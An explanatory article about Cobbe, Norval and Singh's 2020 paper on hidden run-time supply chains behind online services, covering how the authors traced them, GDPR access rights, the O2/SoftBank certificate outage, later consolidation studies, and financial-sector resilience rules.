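# The 2020 paper by Cobbe, Norval and Singh on transparency in online service supply chains

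## What is an online service supply chain, and what did the paper ask about it?

*What lies beneath: transparency in online service supply chains* (2020) is an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* by Jennifer Cobbe, Chris Norval and Jatinder Singh, researchers at the University of Cambridge. It is about the companies that websites and apps depend on while they run, most of which users never hear of. The authors argued that a small number of firms increasingly dominate this infrastructure and that outsiders have hardly any way to find out who supplies whom. They thought nobody could properly decide whether or how to respond to this dominance until outsiders could see who supplies whom.

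An online service supply chain is the set of organisations whose systems work together, while a website or app is running, to deliver what the user sees. The websites and apps that people open directly make up the application layer. Beneath them are infrastructure services, on which developers build other services: hosting, storage, login, analytics (measuring what users do) and content delivery (keeping copies of pages and videos on servers near the user so they load quickly). Cobbe explained this arrangement at a London panel in December 2019, transcribed in isoc.live's *Who Runs the Internet* (2019). An application often relies on many infrastructure services, some of which rely on others, so the whole becomes "a complex system of systems".

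### A supply chain in one app

Suppose a small company offers an app for booking tennis courts. Its staff wrote the screens and booking rules, but login, hosting and analytics each come from a different outside company. The analytics company rents its servers from the same hosting company. A user opens the app to book a court.

When the user taps "sign in", the app sends them to the login company, which receives their email address and password. If the password is correct, the login company sends back a token, a short string of characters that confirms who the user is, usually with their name and email address. The login company now also has a record that this person opened a tennis app at 7.40 on a Tuesday.

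The user then searches for a free court using the tennis company's own software. That software runs on the hosting company's machines, which also store the database of members and bookings. So the token, the search and the booking all go to the hosting company, which sends back the list of free courts and the confirmation.

Meanwhile, a few lines of the analytics company's code inside the app send that company a record of each tap that gives the screen, time, phone model and user number. The analytics company turns the records into charts of how people use the app and sends the charts to the tennis company.

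The analytics company and the hosting company are also linked, though nobody at the tennis company set up that link. The analytics company rents its servers from the hosting company, whose machines therefore store the records of taps and do the calculations. In supply chain terms, the hosting company is upstream of the analytics company, which is upstream of the tennis company. The hosting company also supplies the tennis company directly, so it appears in the chain twice. The tennis company's invoices would show three suppliers but no connection between them, and the user sees only one app with one logo.

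Real chains are longer and include organisations that hardly think of themselves as suppliers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave the example of a home thermostat that relies partly on data from a national weather service. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, observed that many infrastructure companies also depend on others lower down the stack.

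### Why a service differs from a bought component

If the tennis company had bought its analytics as a program and installed it, most of this traffic would not exist. The buyer of a program gets a copy that runs on the buyer's own machines, keeps running if the seller closes down, and sends the seller nothing unless someone built it to. A supplier of a service keeps the component and runs it, so the supplier can change how it works from one day to the next and handles the customer's data each time it runs. Cobbe, Veale and Singh described software development as increasingly a matter of joining up modules "provided as services and controlled by others".

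*Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) dates this shift on the web to the 2000s. Until then, using other people's code had not made it easier for outsiders to track a site's visitors. When sites began to outsource whole functions, each outsourced function added a network connection between the visitor and an outside company's server, which let that company collect data on the visitor's behaviour. Many did, including companies whose service to the site had nothing to do with advertising.

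Most of these connections run through an API, or application programming interface, which lets one organisation's software call on another's. The tennis app can use the login company's systems only by sending a request to that company's API in the form the company prescribes. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open Internet, discussed the control that APIs can give their owners at the 2019 panel. Anyone may build on an open protocol such as SMTP, the common standard for sending email, but the APIs Sullivan had in mind are proprietary, and their owners can change the rules at will. He said that owners had done so more than once to stop somebody who was building a better product than theirs on top of the API.

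Data passes through these channels, and each flow of data from one organisation's system to another's, called a data flow, links members of a chain. Cobbe and colleagues also used data flows as evidence. Cobbe said at the panel that if you can see where the data is going, you can see which services are in use, and they tried to trace the chains this way.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, in effect since May 2018, distinguishes between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The tennis company is the controller of its booking records, and the hosting company is its processor. The analytics company is also a processor as long as it only draws the tennis company's charts. If it also uses the records to improve its own products, it becomes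 a controller for that purpose. The authors used the GDPR mainly to find out who the suppliers were, and data protection was not the paper's main concern.

### The question in the abstract

By 2020, people had been arguing for years about the power of technology companies. Cobbe and colleagues began their abstract by observing that much of the attention had gone to Facebook, Google and Netflix as popular consumer services, and considerably less to the organisations that provide the underlying infrastructure. Because many online services rely on these third parties, Cobbe and colleagues set out to examine consolidation in the supply chains.

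Cobbe, Norval and Singh broadly argue that supporting infrastructure is becoming more centralised, which affects power and resilience. But the chains that tie services to their providers are "relatively hidden", and neither the law nor the available technical methods offer a good way to uncover them. They therefore see more transparency as a "necessary precursor to determining what interventions, if any," consolidation calls for.

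The "if any" is important because Cobbe, Norval and Singh argued for finding out who depends on whom before deciding on a remedy. They did not start from the view that consolidation is harmful and that governments should break up the firms. Someone who thinks large infrastructure companies do more good than harm could accept this argument, because that view depends on the same missing facts.

Some companies known for their consumer services also act as providers behind other services. Google and Facebook run services that people visit directly, but they also supply functions to other companies' websites. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* therefore treats them as a special kind of third party, one with which the user may already have an account. Amazon is a shop and also owns Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing. Emily Taylor of Chatham House, the London institute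 for international affairs, opened the 2019 panel by remarking that below the application layer "the same names keep coming up again and again". The 2020 paper is thus partly about companies that were already under scrutiny, but in a role that had received much less attention.

In the preprint's abstract, dated 6 February 2020, Cobbe and colleagues wrote of "run-time supply chains". The published abstract, as RePEc, a research index, gives it, has "technical supply chains", although Cambridge's own repository record for *What lies beneath* keeps "run-time". "Run-time" is more exact because it separates the paper's subject from what security specialists usually call the software supply chain, meaning the libraries and tools that go into a program before its release. Programmers use "run-time" for the period when a program is executing, rather than when developers write and assemble it. If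 the tennis company's developers copied a free calendar library into their app, the library would belong to the software supply chain. The login company belongs to the run-time supply chain because the app needs it each time somebody signs in.

### Consolidation and the special issue

Consolidation here means the growing control of Internet infrastructure and services by a small number of organisations. The wording comes from Jari Arkko, who wrote another article in the same journal issue, and Gahnberg (2020) quoted it in *Internet Society-Chatham House Collaboration* when introducing that issue. McFadden (2024) still used nearly the same words in *A Taxonomy of Internet Consolidation*, a draft for the engineers who write Internet standards, but reported that people at those engineers' meetings held completely different views of what consolidation meant.

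Email is a good example of this process. Sullivan told the 2019 panel that when he first went online, nearly everybody ran their own mail server, generally badly. By 2019, between five and ten companies ran practically all mail servers, even though the protocol was as open as ever and anyone could still set one up.

The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the Cambridge paper in a special issue on this subject. The issue grew out of the Internet Society's February 2019 report, *Consolidation in the Internet Economy*, which collected figures on several markets. Amazon Web Services had an estimated 51.8% of the world market for basic rented computing in 2018. Of the thousand most popular websites, the share that used a content delivery network rose from 50% in June 2014 to an estimated 87.5% in August 2018, and 474 of the thousand used Amazon's or Akamai's. In a study of a thousand leading domains,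 four companies held about half the market for hosting the records that turn web addresses into the numbers computers use.

The figures are old, but they show the gap that the supply chain paper tried to fill, because each covers only one kind of service. A count of analytics companies would list the tennis app's supplier as an independent firm, and a count of hosting companies would list its hosting provider, but neither would show that the tennis company depends on that provider in two ways. The Internet Society recognised the problem in general terms, writing of "deep dependencies" within and across layers of the Internet as new applications and businesses came to depend on a few privately owned platforms.

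It made no recommendations. In the foreword, Sullivan admitted that the organisation had set itself "an unreasonable task" and had ended with more questions than it began with. Some users had clearly gained better or cheaper services from very large providers, but systems that depended on a single vendor might be more brittle. Sullivan warned against hasty regulation while so much was unclear.

The Internet Society and Chatham House then issued a joint call for papers. They noted that a few companies had come to dominate the services that consumers see, and asked how far similar forces were at work in the Internet's underlying architecture. They wanted evidence and interdisciplinary work. Gahnberg, who works on policy research at the Internet Society, says more than 40 proposals came in. Chatham House's *Internet Consolidation* (2019) lists seven articles from the finished issue, including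 studies of the companies that look up web addresses, the exchange points where networks meet, and Russian and EU policy towards Internet infrastructure. The Internet Society secured open access for the issue and announced it on 7 May 2020. Gahnberg singled out exchange points and the run-time supply chains of applications as areas where consolidation has "vastly different implications".

### The authors and their research group

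All three authors belonged to Cambridge's Compliant and Accountable Systems group, which studies how technology, law and society affect one another. Cobbe had a background in law and a doctorate from Queen's University, Belfast, on machine learning in Internet surveillance. The group describes Norval's field as human-computer interaction, and Norval had spent two years as a data scientist in the games industry. Singh, who leads the group, is a computer scientist with some legal training and commercial experience in health and legal systems. Cobbe is now an associate professor in Cambridge's law faculty, and Singh divides the group's work between Cambridge and a research centre in Germany.

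Cobbe, Norval and Singh had worked on related problems before. Their paper *Decision Provenance* proposed using data flows to make computer systems more accountable. *Reclaiming Data* (2018), which they wrote with Heleen Janssen, examined how hard it can be to identify an app when a person wants to exercise data protection rights. They drew on both interests for the 2020 paper, using technical tools to follow data flows and legal rights to ask companies where the data went.

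## How did the authors try to trace the hidden suppliers, and what did they find?

Cobbe described the investigation at the December 2019 panel, a few months before the article came out. The group tried to trace suppliers by following data flows and by using GDPR rights. With both methods, they found some of the suppliers closest to the user but learned very little about the suppliers behind them.

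### Following data from the user's device

An app that relies on an outside company often contacts that company directly from the user's phone, and anyone who controls the phone can record those contacts. The Mozilla Foundation's *uninvited guests*, a separate investigation of trackers in apps, illustrates the procedure. The researcher reset a Samsung phone to its factory state and created a new Google account for the tests. The researcher then installed one app at a time, scrolled through it for two or three minutes, noted which third parties requested data from the phone, and removed the app.

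Apps normally encrypt their traffic, so a recording would show little more than which servers the phone had contacted. To read the contents, the Mozilla researcher used mitmproxy, a free program that sits between the phone and the Internet. A phone keeps a list of authorities it trusts to verify servers' identities, and the researcher added mitmproxy's certificate to that list. The phone then accepted mitmproxy in place of each company's server, so the program could decrypt the data and pass it on.

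Someone who did this with the tennis app would see the phone exchanging data with the login company, the tennis company's server and the analytics company. The observer could also look up who owns each server's numerical address. This would show that the tennis company's server runs on the hosting company's machines, and it might show the same for the analytics company. But a lookup identifies only the first machine that answers, so if a content delivery company stands in front of the server, the observer gets only that company's name.

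What happens behind the first machine is much harder to see. Suppose the tennis company shows a weather forecast next to each free court. Its server requests the forecast from an outside weather service and puts it into the page it sends to the phone. The phone never contacts the weather service, so a recording of the phone's traffic would contain the forecast but might not show where it came from. The phone is also not involved if the analytics company sends its records to a separate storage company.

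The observer cannot solve this by recording traffic somewhere else. The request from the tennis company's server to the weather service travels through data centres and the cables between them, not through the user's phone or home connection. The network operators carrying it could see that the two servers were communicating, but the contents are usually encrypted, and mitmproxy works only on a device whose list of trusted authorities the observer can change. If both companies rent machines from the same host, the traffic may never leave that host's network.

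Cobbe reported much the same limits, according to the transcript by isoc.live. The group could trace data to some degree if the user sent it directly to an infrastructure service or received it directly from one. At the second and third levels there was "almost a barrier", and Cobbe knew of very few technical ways past it.

Even the visible part of a chain can change from one use to the next. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh gave the example of a system that looks for faces in a video stream. When it detects one, it may send the image to a separate recognition service, which has its own supply chain. If nobody walked past the camera during a test, the recognition service would not appear in the results.

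### Asking the companies

Cobbe told the panel that few laws require enough openness for an outsider to trace a supply chain. The group tried using the GDPR, which requires companies to process personal data fairly and transparently. In theory, this should let people find out where their data goes.

People have two main ways to find out who a company's hidden suppliers are. They can read its privacy policy, where companies usually disclose what they must tell people about their use of personal data. They can also send a subject access request, a legal demand to be told what data an organisation holds on them and who receives it. The company must normally answer free of charge.

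Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use nearly the same words to describe what companies must disclose about recipients. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else. Both require the company to provide "the recipients or categories of recipients of the personal data, if any". Article 15, which covers access requests, refers to "recipients or categories of recipient". On a natural reading, the word "or" gives the company a choice. The tennis company could name its three suppliers, or it could say it shares data with providers of login, hosting and analytics services.

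Cobbe said that subject access requests sometimes brought back information, but that most of what companies disclosed was not useful. Companies tended to give categories of recipients. For example, a company might say that it transferred data to a range of third parties for analytics without identifying any of them.

This is a particular problem for anyone studying consolidation. If ten apps each report that they use "a hosting provider", their answers don't show whether they depend on ten different companies or all on the same one. Cobbe also acknowledged that a very detailed answer could overwhelm an ordinary user.

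Other parts of the GDPR are more helpful in theory. Under Article 15, a company that did not collect the data from the person must also provide any available information about the source, so a request can in principle trace data backwards as well as forwards. Under Article 19, which does not mention categories of recipients, a company that corrects, erases or restricts the use of someone's data must inform each recipient unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person about those recipients if asked. However, a researcher who wanted the names would first need grounds for demanding a correction, erasure or restriction.

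Companies also have reasons to be vague. Cobbe thought that much of the information might be commercially sensitive and that commercial pressures mostly discouraged companies from revealing data flows. Recital 63 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, provides that the right of access should not harm trade secrets, although a company may not use this as a reason to withhold everything.

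### When a company cannot find the person's data

When someone asks who received their data, the company sometimes cannot answer because it cannot tell which data is theirs. *Reclaiming Data* (Norval, Cobbe and colleagues, 2018) looked at apps that collect personal data without asking for a name or email address. These apps usually identify users by a string of characters that the phone's operating system or the app generates. Users rarely see this string, so they usually cannot quote it when they write to the company.

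The problem grew partly out of a privacy improvement. All apps on an iPhone could once read the same device identifier. Media reports revealed that some app companies were sharing it with advertising firms, which used it to build profiles of people across apps. In 2012, Apple began rejecting apps that read this identifier. It also created a new one that is different for each developer. Google made a similar change to Android in 2017. Phone owners could look up the old identifiers, with varying ease, but they can see the new ones only if an app's developer chooses to display them.

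Norval and colleagues noticed that people often had to register for an app, or connect it to an account such as Facebook, before they could use their rights. People who wanted to limit what a company knew about them therefore had to give it more information. One of the researchers' own requests went better. The company asked them for a link from the app's share feature, used a code in the link to find their records, and answered the request. The researchers suggested that other apps could display a similar code on a help page or include a button for making requests.

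The tennis app's user would have this difficulty with the analytics company, which receives only a user number and some details of the phone, but not with the tennis company, which has their email address. The analytics company also might not have to answer, because Article 15 places the duty on controllers, and the company is a controller only when it uses the records for its own purposes. A researcher therefore cannot count on tracing a chain by sending a new request to each company that the last one named.

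The legal route can reveal only suppliers that handle personal data. The app depends on the weather service for part of what it shows, but that service would not appear in anybody's answer, because a request for the forecast at a tennis court contains no personal data and so the GDPR gives the user no right to know about it.

### What the investigation found

Cobbe told the panel that the group had found "some evidence of consolidation", with Google and Facebook "absolutely dominant in many areas" and Amazon also a big player. Cobbe's summary included no counts of services or suppliers. Cobbe said the group did not have enough evidence to work out exactly what was going on and lacked the legal and technical means to look further.

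The method probably explains part of Google and Facebook's prominence. Both supply functions such as analytics, login and advertising, which often involve direct contact with the user's device, the easiest kind of contact for an observer to record. A company that sells only to other infrastructure companies would hardly show up, however large it was. Google and Facebook may well have dominated the part of the chain that the group could see, but we can't infer from this who dominated the rest.

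Traffic recorded from users' phones could give a misleading picture of the market. Ten apps might each use a different analytics company, while all ten analytics companies keep their records with the same storage company. Someone recording the traffic would count ten suppliers with a tenth of the market each, and might conclude that the market was healthy and competitive. The storage company would not appear in the recordings, even though a single failure there could affect every app.

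The deeper levels could also be less concentrated than the top one. Cobbe similarly told the panel that some kinds of service might be more consolidated than others, and that researchers would need to map the data flows to find out. To help with that mapping, Cobbe wanted policymakers to ask service providers where their data goes, which other services they use and why.

Cobbe and Singh described the situation more confidently in *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021), the Compliant and Accountable Systems research group's submission to the UK's competition authority. They wrote that the infrastructure beneath consumer services was "heavily consolidated around relatively few companies". They named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the main ones, and also more specialised firms such as Cloudflare, which provides content delivery and protection against attacks, and Okta, which provides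 identity services. They argued that a market could look diverse to consumers while the infrastructure beneath it was much less so, and cited the 2020 article as having identified consolidation at this level.

The 2021 list leaves out Facebook and puts Microsoft near the top, although Cobbe had not mentioned Microsoft when summarising the results in 2019. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the submission was about cloud infrastructure, where Microsoft is a major supplier, while the 2019 summary described what the group had found by following data. Figures such as Amazon's share of the market for rented computing support the claim that hosting is concentrated. The tracing alone could not have shown how concentrated the deeper levels were, because it barely reached them.

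### Has the legal route improved?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, later considered the meaning of "recipients or categories of recipient" in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). The case began with a request much like those the Cambridge group had relied on. In January 2019 a man known in the case as RW asked Österreichische Post, Austria's main postal company, what personal data it held on him and who had received it. The company replied that it used data in publishing telephone directories and offered it to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website for more information.

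RW sued to get the names. During the case, Österreichische Post disclosed that it had passed his data to customers including mail-order advertisers, IT companies, mailing list providers, charities and political parties, but it still gave only categories. Two Austrian courts ruled against him because they read Article 15 as letting the company choose between names and categories. Austria's Supreme Court was unsure that this was right and referred the question to the CJEU.

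The CJEU ruled on 12 January 2023, almost four years after RW's request. According to the court's press release, *Every person has the right to know* (2023), a company that receives an access request must provide the actual identity of the recipients. The court noted that people need the right of access to use their other rights, such as correcting or erasing their data or suing if they suffer damage.

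A company may give categories of recipients instead only if it is not yet possible to identify the recipients, or if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The ruling binds courts across the EU, but not those in the UK, which had already left.

The ruling makes supply chains easier to trace, because the tennis company could no longer answer an access request by mentioning only "a hosting provider" if it knew which one it used. A researcher who sent requests to ten such companies could see whether they all named the same host. But the ruling concerned access requests under Article 15, so it did not settle how much detail companies must put in their privacy policies under Articles 13 and 14. Those policies are easier to study in bulk because anyone can read them, whereas an access request has to come from a person whose data the company holds.

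Researchers still combine several kinds of evidence. *Extraction-by-design*, an audit of 14 of the most downloaded Android apps for tracking a baby's development, used privacy policies, app walkthroughs and the apps' manifests, files that declare an app's components and the permissions it requests. All 14 apps shared data with third parties, and the data included due dates and pregnancy losses. A manifest can reveal outside code built into an app, but it does not show what happens to data after it reaches a company's servers.

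The first exception is the more serious limitation for supply chain research. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often no one beyond that. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh welcomed the ruling because it might help people understand data flows. But they warned that a company that did not know the recipients could go back to giving only categories of recipient, which they considered much less useful. For example, if the analytics company's storage provider passed records to another firm, the tennis company might not know that firm existed and so could not name it to a user who asked.

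## Why does it matter who the hidden suppliers are, and is transparency the right remedy?

Cobbe and colleagues were concerned about how consolidation affects resilience and power. If many apps rely on one infrastructure company and its systems fail, the apps can all fail together. Cobbe told the Chatham House panel that some of these apps may be trivial, but society may depend on others. Cobbe also worried about emergent behaviour, meaning effects nobody designed that arise when many systems interact. Taylor, who chaired the panel, recalled an example from the paper in which a single expired certificate cut off O2, a British mobile network, and another network in Japan.

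### The expired certificate

O2 and the Japanese network, SoftBank, both used software from Ericsson, a Swedish equipment maker, to manage phones' data connections as people moved around. Ericsson had hardcoded a security certificate into the software, meaning it was written into the program itself. Systems use these certificates to check each other's identity, and each certificate stops working after a set date. This one expired at 4.30 a.m. on 6 December 2018 and the software failed, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report on the incident by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

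According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), its own outage began at 1.39 p.m. in Japan (4.39 a.m. in Britain). All the Ericsson switches that carried SoftBank's mobile data, in both Tokyo and Osaka, malfunctioned. Having two centres did not help, because both ran the same software. SoftBank restored service at 6.04 p.m., after almost four and a half hours, by going back to an older version.

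O2 needed much longer to restore service. Its engineers and Ericsson's took about 12 hours to find a fix, then brought the network back in stages so that returning traffic would not overload it. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other mobile brands on its network.

People in Japan could not call for a fire engine or an ambulance, according to The Japan Times' *Ericsson boss apologizes faulty software behind huge SoftBank service disruption* (2018). In Britain, some rail passengers who had relied on their phones had to buy new tickets, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Supply chain disruption hits O2 network causing global outage*.

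Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) mentioned only "a limited number of customers in multiple countries", but Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed at operators in 11 countries. The effects were probably mild in most of those countries. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) compared hundreds of networks and found a sudden, significant loss of 4G at only three: O2, SoftBank and Mobifone in Vietnam.

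This is a good example of a shared supplier causing failures on opposite sides of the world, but a weaker example of a hidden supplier, because O2 knew that it used Ericsson's software. A list of O2's suppliers would therefore not have prevented the outage. O2 did not know that the software contained a hardcoded certificate. Ofcom found that nobody had told O2 about this risk, that O2's tests were not designed to find such an error, and that O2 had not broken its legal duty to protect its network.

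Ericsson was better hidden from companies further downstream. If the tennis company's users were on O2, they could not book a court from their phones that day, even though the login, hosting and analytics companies were working normally. The tennis company had no contract with Ericsson and no particular reason to know that its bookings depended on Ericsson's software.

### Power over the companies downstream

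A provider can have power over its customers even when its systems work. The tennis company's host could raise its prices, change its API in a way that broke the app, or close the account. The tennis company could move to another host, but it would have to transfer its database and perhaps rewrite parts of its software. The tennis company would also suffer if the host closed the analytics company's account, and it would have no say in that decision.

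Cobbe told the panel that a very small number of companies played a critical role in society without accountability and could use their power more or less as they wished. An audience member suggested that the Internet might need large companies or governments to push through long-delayed technical improvements. Cobbe thought it was a bad sign that anyone could imagine one company changing how the infrastructure worked, and preferred to wait for a government to make such changes.

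Jesse Sowell of Texas A&M University, another member of the panel, blamed bad governance rather than size. Sowell studied Internet exchange points, where networks connect to pass traffic to each other. Around 2008, Paris had eight to ten small exchanges, most of them badly run. Google, Akamai and two French companies asked the industry whether it would pay for a shared one. The resulting exchange, France-IX, became one of the most successful in Europe. The networks that use such exchanges also help govern them, under rules that stop an exchange from competing with its users or favouring some of them. Sowell wanted to adapt these rules for the large platforms.

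Cobbe doubted that infrastructure could ever be neutral. A company that protects websites against attacks, for example, has to decide whether to protect a site where people learn how to attack mosques, as happened in Christchurch. An audience member from Fujitsu said that competitors had cooperated on exchange points for economic and technical reasons, but that it would be harder to get them to cooperate higher up, where there is more money to be made. Exchange points save their members money, whereas a company like Amazon Web Services sells hosting, so it has much less reason to let its customers help run it.

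### Measuring consolidation since 2020

In *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025) measured consolidation much more systematically than the Cambridge group had, using the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries. For each site, they identified the company that delivered its home page, which they called the hosting provider. They also identified the company that handled its records in the domain name system (DNS), which turns web addresses into numbers, and the certificate authority that vouched for its identity.

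They divided dependence into centralisation, the concentration of sites on a few providers, and regionalisation, dependence within and between countries. Earlier studies had usually measured centralisation by adding up the shares of the largest few providers, which can hide how much the largest one dominates. The top five hosts served 59% of popular sites in both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, but the largest host had 42% in Azerbaijan and 33% in Hong Kong.

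Habib and colleagues instead compared the real distribution of sites with an imaginary one in which every site has its own provider. Their score measures how much "work" it would take to turn the first into the second. If C is the number of sites and aᵢ is the number that use provider i, the score is:

S = Σ(aᵢ/C)² − 1/C

If five of ten sites use one host, three use another, and the last two each have their own, the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.36. Subtracting 1/10 gives a score of 0.26. The score would be 0 if every site had its own host and 0.9 if all ten shared one. Because the formula squares each share, the host with half the sites accounts for 0.25 of the 0.36.

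Apart from the subtraction, this is the index US competition authorities use to measure market concentration. They consider a market competitive below 0.10 and highly concentrated above 0.18. In May 2023 the average score for hosting across the 150 countries was 0.14. Thailand had the highest score, 0.35, with 60% of its popular sites on Cloudflare. Iran had the lowest, 0.04, and its largest host served 14% of its popular sites. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was the largest.

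Concentration was greater among certificate authorities. The sites used only 45 of them, and seven of those served 98% of sites. Habib and colleagues did not think this was necessarily bad, because many small authorities struggle to meet the operational requirements and having fewer authorities gives attackers fewer targets.

Repeat hosting measurements in May 2025 showed little change overall. Cloudflare's share had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Brazil's centralisation score had risen from 0.14 to 0.24, while Russia's had fallen slightly. These results support the Cambridge group's view that a few companies dominate much of the infrastructure, but give only limited support to the idea that centralisation is increasing everywhere.

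A country can also have a low score and still depend on another country. Turkmenistan had the second-lowest score for hosting, but Russian companies hosted 33% of its popular sites and local companies only 4%. A political dispute could therefore affect many sites at once even though no single company dominated.

Habib and colleagues traced hosting about as far as the Cambridge group did, because they could identify only the last company to handle a page before it reached the user. They also did not count login or analytics services.

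Their score also does not show whether a site would stop working if a provider failed. Kashaf, Dou and colleagues looked for these critical dependencies in *A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa*. A site depends critically on an outside DNS or content delivery company if it has no second provider. It depends critically on a certificate authority if visitors' browsers have to contact the authority to check that the site's certificate is still valid. In 2022, 93% of the popular sites they examined from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa had at least one critical dependency.

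For some services, researchers can also look further up the chain. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) examined the providers that websites used and the services on which those providers relied. It started from an attack on Dyn, a DNS company, that had taken several popular services offline. Most of the websites studied had little or no backup, and indirect dependencies increased the risk. This tracing is possible partly because DNS records are public, whereas no similar public record shows where an analytics company stores its data.

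### Transparency before intervention

Taylor asked Cobbe why internet users should care about the details of a supply chain. Cobbe replied that many would not, and that transparency would mainly benefit researchers, policymakers and regulators.

Cobbe thought this would probably require legal reform, since the GDPR and other laws were not sufficient. Companies would also need stronger incentives to disclose their data flows. Asked which government should act, Cobbe pointed to Europe. The size of the European market had helped the GDPR influence privacy law and technology elsewhere, so Europe could lead again without a worldwide agreement.

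The paper leaves open whether any intervention is necessary, but on the panel, Cobbe called for governments to be "much more interventionist, less reactive". Cobbe was unsure about breaking up the companies, because doing so assumes that a market could solve the problem.

Sullivan, the head of the Internet Society, added an engineering argument for transparency. A developer may design a service to survive the failure of any one supplier without realising that all the suppliers depend on the same company "three steps down". Sullivan had seen this with data centres that paid for several separate connections. The cables all ran through the same trench a few kilometres away, where a digger could cut them together.

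The panel discussed the same problem in banking. Maria Farrell, a technology writer, said that Akamai, a content delivery company, had told her it served 19 of the top 20 American banks and was not worried because it was good at its job. Cobbe did not want to rely on such companies' "delusions of infallibility". Another audience member assumed that large banks used four or five cloud suppliers. Taylor answered that this would make the banks resilient only if those suppliers did not all depend on one provider, which nobody could check without knowing the supply chains.

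### Objections to the argument

Sullivan agreed about hidden points of failure, but he also defended large providers to the panel. He said Amazon rented out, by the hour, facilities that nobody in the world could have afforded to build ten years earlier, so a new company could start cheaply, without its own data centre. The tennis company, for example, might not exist if it had needed to buy servers first. Sullivan acknowledged that the costs could bankrupt a company as it grew, but wanted people to consider the benefits as well.

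Sullivan also recalled that people had once expected AOL, and later Microsoft, to control the Internet. AOL had faded, and Microsoft was still strong but no longer seemed so threatening. This is a reason not to assume that today's leaders will last, but it does not show that the infrastructure will become less concentrated, and Sullivan's own example of email is evidence against that.

Gahnberg quoted an editorial for the journal's special issue, in which Sullivan wrote that consolidation raises serious legal and social issues but "only sometimes presents an issue for the Internet itself". Cobbe and colleagues could accept this, because they were concerned with the effects on society. The Internet can keep carrying traffic while a handful of companies decide who may use a particular service.

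Sullivan and Cobbe differed more over the role of government. Sullivan called the hope that breaking up the companies would fix everything "magical thinking", and objected to replacing a company's central control with a government's. Sullivan argued that the Internet had worked because its designers expected parts of it to fail and built it to be reliable anyway. Even so, Sullivan thought that in some urgent cases people needed to trace a supply chain all the way back. Sullivan said the US Department of Defense probably knew who owned its cables and could insist on alternatives, and asked why only it should be able to do that.

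A different objection is that people can know about a dependence and still do nothing. People already knew, without a new transparency law, that much of the Internet depended on Amazon. Yet on 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and many other services. An automated system had left a DNS record blank for a database service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and other Amazon services relied on that database.

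Companies often accept this risk because the alternatives are expensive or worse. *Digital resilience*, an article about web outages by the consultancy Grant Thornton, attributes the concentration to the speed, global reach and security that the large providers offer. A company that wanted to stay online during an Amazon outage might have to keep a second copy of its systems with another provider and pay engineers to maintain both.

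The outage shows that knowing the names of the largest suppliers is not enough, though it does not refute the paper, which never presents transparency as a cure. Some customers outside the United States had problems because they used Amazon functions, or had suppliers, that relied on the Virginia region. To prepare for such a failure, a company would need to know which functions depend on which region, and have the money and motivation to arrange a backup.

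### What the law now requires

Regulators have begun to ask for some of this information in industries where failures are especially serious. After the O2 outage, Ofcom reminded telecoms companies that they remain responsible for their networks even when they outsource parts of them. It also began asking how they manage security certificates, and said it would expect them to get specific assurances from their suppliers.

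Financial companies in the EU have broader duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Each company must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also include the subcontractors that underpin it. For example, if a bank runs its payments on software hosted on Amazon's servers, it must record both the software company and Amazon.

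Supervisors collect the registers and use them to identify suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which brought them under direct European oversight. Cobbe and colleagues recommended a similar sequence, but in this case lawmakers decided on the form of intervention before they had the registers.

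The UK's rules on critical third parties, which also took effect in January 2025, place duties on the supplier rather than the bank, but only if the Treasury has designated that supplier. The Treasury can do so if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must manage the risks in its own supply chain and map the resources, including outside suppliers, that it needs to provide its most important services to financial companies.

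Both sets of rules give information to regulators, who were among the people Cobbe most wanted to help. Companies do not have to publish this information, which avoids some of the conflict with commercial secrecy. But independent researchers cannot use the registers to study consolidation, and neither regime covers online services in general. If the tennis company's host also served banks, supervisors could see from DORA registers how much the banks relied on it, but not that the tennis company or the analytics company did too.

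## How did the argument carry over to AI services?

A company that wants AI in its app rarely builds its own model. It usually sends data through an API to a model on another company's computers and gets an answer back. AI sold this way is another infrastructure service. Members of the Cambridge group applied their supply chain argument to it in 2021 and 2023, drawing on an idea for recording data flows that they had proposed before the 2020 paper.

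### Recording data as it moves

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observed that people who wanted to hold algorithms to account mostly examined the algorithms themselves. But many automated decisions depend on several systems run by different organisations, and anyone following the data usually loses track of it when it passes from one to the next.

Singh and colleagues proposed that organisations keep provenance records, which describe where data came from, where it went and how each system processed it. They wanted to use these records to reconstruct what led to a decision and what followed from it. Scientists already kept such records so that others could repeat their work.

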